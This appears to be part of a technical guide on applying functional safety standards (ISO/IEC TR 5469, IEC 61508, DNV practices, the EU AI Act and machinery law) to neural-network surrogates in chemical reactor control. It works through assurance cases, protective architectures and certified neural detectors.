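The technology class depends on which methods are available to achieve the necessary safety properties. In Class I, developers can use existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the properties. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One component can contain elements of several classes. For example, the libraries that multiply a network's weights may be in Class I while the trained model is in Class II or III.

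At levels A1 to C, a Class I component follows existing standards, and a Class II component needs additional requirements suited to its level. For Class III, TR 5469 gives no acceptable route at any of these levels. At level D, existing methods are enough for every class because the safety case depends on the separation. Only level D permits a model to keep learning in operation. At the other levels, continued learning would move the model away from the behavior that engineers had tested.

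For the cooled reactor, the class depends strongly on the form of the model. If engineers fit only the two constants in the straight line of $\ln k$ against $1/T$, a chemist can compare both with laboratory measurements. TR 5469 allows Class I for learned parameters that engineers can analyse and verify in this way. A small network with proven limits on its output and gains is a candidate for Class II. A large network trained on plant records, with no complete specification of the correct outputs, may be in Class III. A new method that provides the missing evidence can move a network from Class III to Class II without any change to its weights.

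### The four uses of a surrogate in this scheme

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers safety functions, so it does not give methods for AI in inherently safe design or in information for users. Operator training is closest to information for users. The placements below are therefore an interpretation.

| Use of the surrogate | Usage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training operators | Outside the scheme, but best treated as C | Training affects how often operators respond correctly to an alarm |
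| Advising operators | C, or A if the plant relies on the advice for protection | Bad advice can cause a demand on the trip |
| Controlling the plant beneath an independent safety system | C | The controller changes how often the trip must act |
| Performing the safety function | A1 | The network decides whether to trip |

TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate. To place a controller at level D, engineers would therefore have to show that it can't affect the trip's demand rate, even if the trip is on separate hardware. This is difficult when the controller sets the coolant temperature.

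Level B covers the use of a surrogate to calculate a trip setting. This use is easy to overlook because the surrogate never runs in the plant, but its error still affects the safety function. Engineers can avoid most of this risk by recalculating the final setting with the first-principles model and checking that model against laboratory data.

### Conventional protection around a network

According to TR 5469, using an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to improving the AI alone. The report describes three architectures that engineers can use separately or together: a conventional backup, a supervisor that limits the network, and a vote among the outputs of several models.

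With a backup, a monitor checks the network's inputs, outputs or internal signals and switches to a simpler controller or a shutdown when they look abnormal. The monitor must act while the plant can still reach a safe state. In the earlier example, the reactor at 380 K is heating at 555 K per minute, and coolant 50 K colder would reduce that rate by only about 105 K per minute, so switching to the backup at that point would be too late to help.

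A supervisor leaves the network in control but limits its moves. The safe range of moves for the reactor depends on the temperature and concentration already in the tank, so a fixed limit on the network's output, such as a maximum coolant temperature, is not enough. For systems of this kind, TR 5469 describes barrier functions, which define a set of states that the plant can't leave under suitable control. Calculating the barrier requires a plant model, so an error in the model's heat-transfer value can put the barrier in the wrong place.

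Redundant models help if they fail in different circumstances. TR 5469 recommends giving them different teams, training data, sensors and hardware, among other measures. For the reactor, a conventional temperature trip adds much more diversity than another network trained on the same simulator, because the trip doesn't predict anything.

### The next editions

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected to be published in early 2027 (61508 Association, *Standards Development*). According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on part 1 closed on November 13, 2026, and the software part has reached the same stage.

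BSI, Britain's standards body, published a draft scope of part 1 for comment, which adopts the classes from TR 5469. Under this draft, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software if it also meets the additional requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft's only provision for Class III is that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs the algorithm. A supplier could therefore advertise a SIL-rated computer running a Class III network, although the rating would not cover the network's predictions.

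For the software part, IEC also lists new requirements for regression testing and offline support tools, which could affect the programs that developers use to train and convert networks. A separate annex covers "data driven systems", which in IEC 61508 means software that engineers configure with data, such as a table of interlocks. The annex does not set rules for machine learning.

TS 22440, which a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing, will turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements. It is for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was at the ISO/IEC committee-draft stage, with comments due by April 11, 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the document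 it relies on for Class II. Until both are available, developers must negotiate with their assessor over what evidence is needed. In February 2025, safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless trains, said the standards had no generally accepted "recipe" for AI that fulfils a SIL.

### DNV's recommended practices

DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that works widely in the energy industry, publishes voluntary practices that a plant can write into a contract. These practices are useful for surrogates in training and control, where no SIL applies to the model. RP-0513 covers simulation models built from first principles and excludes data-driven models, which RP-0510 covers.

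For a surrogate network trained on a simulator, RP-0513 is relevant to the gap between the simulator and the plant, and RP-0510 to the gap between the surrogate and the simulator. Passing each assessment separately isn't enough, because the errors can add up. If predictions must be within 3 K of the plant's actual values and the simulator can be off by 2 K, the surrogate may differ from the simulator by at most 1 K. Someone has to divide the allowed error between the two before the assessments start.

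The simulator also affects the second assessment because it usually supplies the test data. TR 5469 likewise expects engineers to validate simulation tools before using them to approve an AI system, by showing that the tools suit the purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, contain correct code and data, and match reality closely enough. A simulator built for steady-state design could pass these checks for normal operation and still be unsuitable for testing a training surrogate on runaways.

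DNV's RP-0671 covers the whole AI-enabled system, including the software, equipment and people around the model. It recommends making claims about the system and supporting each with evidence, as in an assurance case.

### An assurance case for the reactor surrogate

An assurance case breaks its main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. A good case also records what would make each claim false, so operators know when it no longer applies.

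The best-known method for building a safety case for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. In its six stages, developers define the component's role in the system's safety, turn this into measurable requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the finished model on data not used in development, and show that it works when installed in the system. Each stage produces a section of the safety case and the evidence for it. If the evidence is too weak, developers return to an earlier stage. The hazard analysis has to come before AMLAS, which does not identify the plant's hazards or set the SIL.

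Suppose a surrogate predicts the reactor's temperature for a predictive controller, which is backed up by an independent trip. Under the hazard analysis, the control system may start at most one runaway in ten years. A trial would take too long to demonstrate this rate directly, so the safety case has to combine evidence about the surrogate with limits that hold whatever it predicts. The top claim is that the controller starts at most 0.1 runaways a year while the coolant stays at or below 298 K and the jacket keeps at least 90% of its clean heat transfer.

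| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator represents the plant closely enough | Comparisons with plant records and laboratory tests of the reaction | A second reaction missing from the simulator |
| The surrogate stays within 1 K of the simulator on at least 99.9% of cases in each region | 4,603 new cases per region without a larger error, and separate tests over long runs | Conditions chosen by the optimizer that differ from the test cases |
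| Warmer coolant never lowers the predicted steady temperature | A verifier's proof for the installed weights | Retraining after the proof |
| The controller hands over when the surrogate leaves its domain | Missed-alarm tests in the plant and trials of the fallback | New catalyst, which can leave every input normal |
| The coolant never exceeds 298 K | A separate limiter, tested at commissioning | An operator who overrides the limiter |
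| The jacket keeps 90% of its heat transfer | Regular estimates from the measured heat balance | Fouling that builds up faster than the checks allow |

The last two claims depend on each other. When fouling has removed 10% of the heat transfer, the reactor's runaway threshold is just under 300 K, so the 298 K limit leaves a margin of less than 2 K. At a 20% loss, the same balances give a threshold between 295 and 296 K, so the limiter would hold the coolant at a temperature that causes a runaway. The plant must therefore lower the limit or clean the jacket before the loss reaches 10%.

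For a training surrogate, the top claim would be about what operators learn, for example that every exercise on the approved list ends in the same state and triggers the same alarms as it does on the simulator. Most of the evidence about data and errors could be the same. The limiter would be irrelevant, and the list of malfunctions would become the most important part of the case.

An assurance case makes its gaps easier to find, but it can also make weak evidence look orderly. Because the people who write it want it to succeed, an independent reviewer should try to refute each claim, starting with those that rely on the same assumption.

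### When European law applies

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight and show adequate accuracy. Two ways a system can qualify as high-risk are relevant to process plants. Both depend on the term "safety component", which covers a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

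One route covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list oil refining or chemical production, but it could cover a European geothermal power station or a plant that treats gas for the public network.

The other route covers safety components of products under listed EU safety laws, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The list includes the laws on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, so the Act can cover equipment in a refinery. Under the pressure equipment law, a device that shuts a process down to keep a vessel within its limits can be a "safety accessory". If a supplier sold such a device that used a neural network to decide when to shut the process down, it could be high-risk.

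Most other refinery surrogates probably fall outside the high-risk category. A model that recommends set points or controls a column protected by an independent trip usually performs no safety function, although the part of the definition about dangerous failures could arguably cover it. A model that only drives a training simulator also falls outside the category. However, the Act's separate rules on employment may apply if an AI system grades the trainees and the company uses the grades to decide on promotion or allocate work.

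A surrogate might not count as an AI system, because European Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some uses of machine learning to speed up established physics simulations. The guidelines are not binding, and a company would be unwise to rely on them for a network that makes safety decisions.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set application dates of August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for safety components of regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Plants should check the latest consolidated text before relying on either pair of dates.

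The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines that contain such systems. Compressors and centrifuges count as machines, but a distillation column or reactor vessel on its own usually doesn't. Whether a network "evolves" if its developers freeze it before sale is also debatable, so a supplier should settle that with the assessment body before designing the product.

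The Seveso III Directive still applies to uses outside these laws. It requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, but it sets no special rules for neural networks.

### British and American regulators

In Britain and the United States, general process-safety duties apply to a surrogate if it can affect a major hazard. Neither country has a process-safety rule written for neural networks.

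In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations require operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats IEC 61511 as good practice for safety instrumented systems. In its published approach to AI, HSE expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, and controls that reduce the risks, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty applies to a refinery's AI controller even if the refinery describes it as an optimization tool.

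The US process safety management rule requires plants to conduct a hazard analysis and update it at least every five years. It also requires employers to document that equipment follows recognized and generally accepted good engineering practice. The rule does not name IEC 61511, but plants widely use the US version of the standard to show such practice for safety instrumented systems. The Environmental Protection Agency's risk management rule imposes similar duties to protect people outside the plant. If a learned controller changes how often a trip must act, the plant must revise the hazard analysis under either rule, in addition to completing the management-of-change review.

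### Neural detectors with a SIL rating

Some certified safety equipment already uses neural networks, though in detectors rather than process surrogates. MSA Safety's *FL4000 Brochure* (2024) describes an industrial flame detector in which a neural network classifies the processed signals from four infrared sensors. The brochure lists the detector as "SIL 3 Suitable, FM Certified to IEC 61508". The network is meant to prevent false alarms from sources such as lightning, sunlight and arc welding, according to the manual from General Monitors, the MSA company that makes the detector.

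MSA's Observer-i detects gas leaks by their ultrasonic noise. Its classic mode reports the sound level, and its neural mode also gives a warning or an alarm. The *Observer i Data Sheet* (2024) lists the instrument as FM-certified to IEC 61508 at SIL 3.

These ratings have a narrow scope. FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024), for a General Monitors device first certified in April 2009, covers only the analog output and low-demand use. Its rating is based on a test every 90 days and a four-hour repair. By the formula for hidden failures, testing the device only once a year would make its average probability of failure about four times as high. That probability covers only hardware failures, so tests with real fires are needed to measure the chance that a working detector mistakes a fire for sunlight.

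The plant must also still check the whole safety function. According to BSI, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 states that the standard does not assign a final SIL to only part of a safety function.

A more recent case is a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta. It detects people near dangerous machinery and stops the machine. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), Invanta says the sensor is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the standard, and calls it the first of its kind. The announcement does not name the certifier.

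All three products detect something already present, such as a flame, a leak or a person in front of a machine, which developers can stage for a test. A reactor surrogate has to predict what will happen next, in conditions that nobody wants to create for a test. These certificates therefore show that a neural network can be part of certified equipment, but they offer little support for a trip that relies on a surrogate.

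### Whether to let a network perform a safety function

The simplest policy is to keep neural networks out of safety functions. ISO/IEC notes that some standards already forbid AI in these functions. A conventional temperature trip compares a measurement with a fixed limit, so engineers can understand it completely and test it with a simulated signal. It needs no training data and works even in conditions nobody foresaw, if the hazard affects the measured temperature early enough for the trip to act. Using a network in the trip would also weaken the trip's independence from the learned controller, which is what makes learned control acceptable.

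Supporters of admitting neural networks reply that some hazards have no simple signal. A flame detector with a plain threshold may respond to sunlight, and operators may switch off a detector that keeps raising false alarms. In the reactor, unreacted A can build up while the tank is cool and cause a runaway reaction later, so a temperature trip acts late. A network that estimated the concentration of A could warn earlier. But a heat balance can often provide the same estimate from equations that engineers can check, so a plant should try the heat balance first.

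If a network is still worth having, it is safer to let it add trips than veto alarms. A network that can veto an alarm may suppress a real one, so its errors are dangerous, as in the flame detector. A network that can only add a trip leaves the conventional trip's protection in place. If the hazard analysis gives this network no credit for reducing risk, the SIL calculation does not depend on it, and the arrangement fits level C. Once the analysis does give it credit, the network becomes part of a safety function at level A1 and needs the corresponding evidence.

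Even an added trip can create risk, because each needless trip forces the plant through an extra shutdown and start-up, and start-up is one of the times when the reactor is closest to runaway. A network that checks the reactor every 30 seconds makes about a million decisions a year, so keeping needless trips to one a year requires a false-trip rate of about one in a million. It is usually better to let the network raise an alarm or lower the coolant temperature within fixed limits, and to base the trip on the measured temperature.
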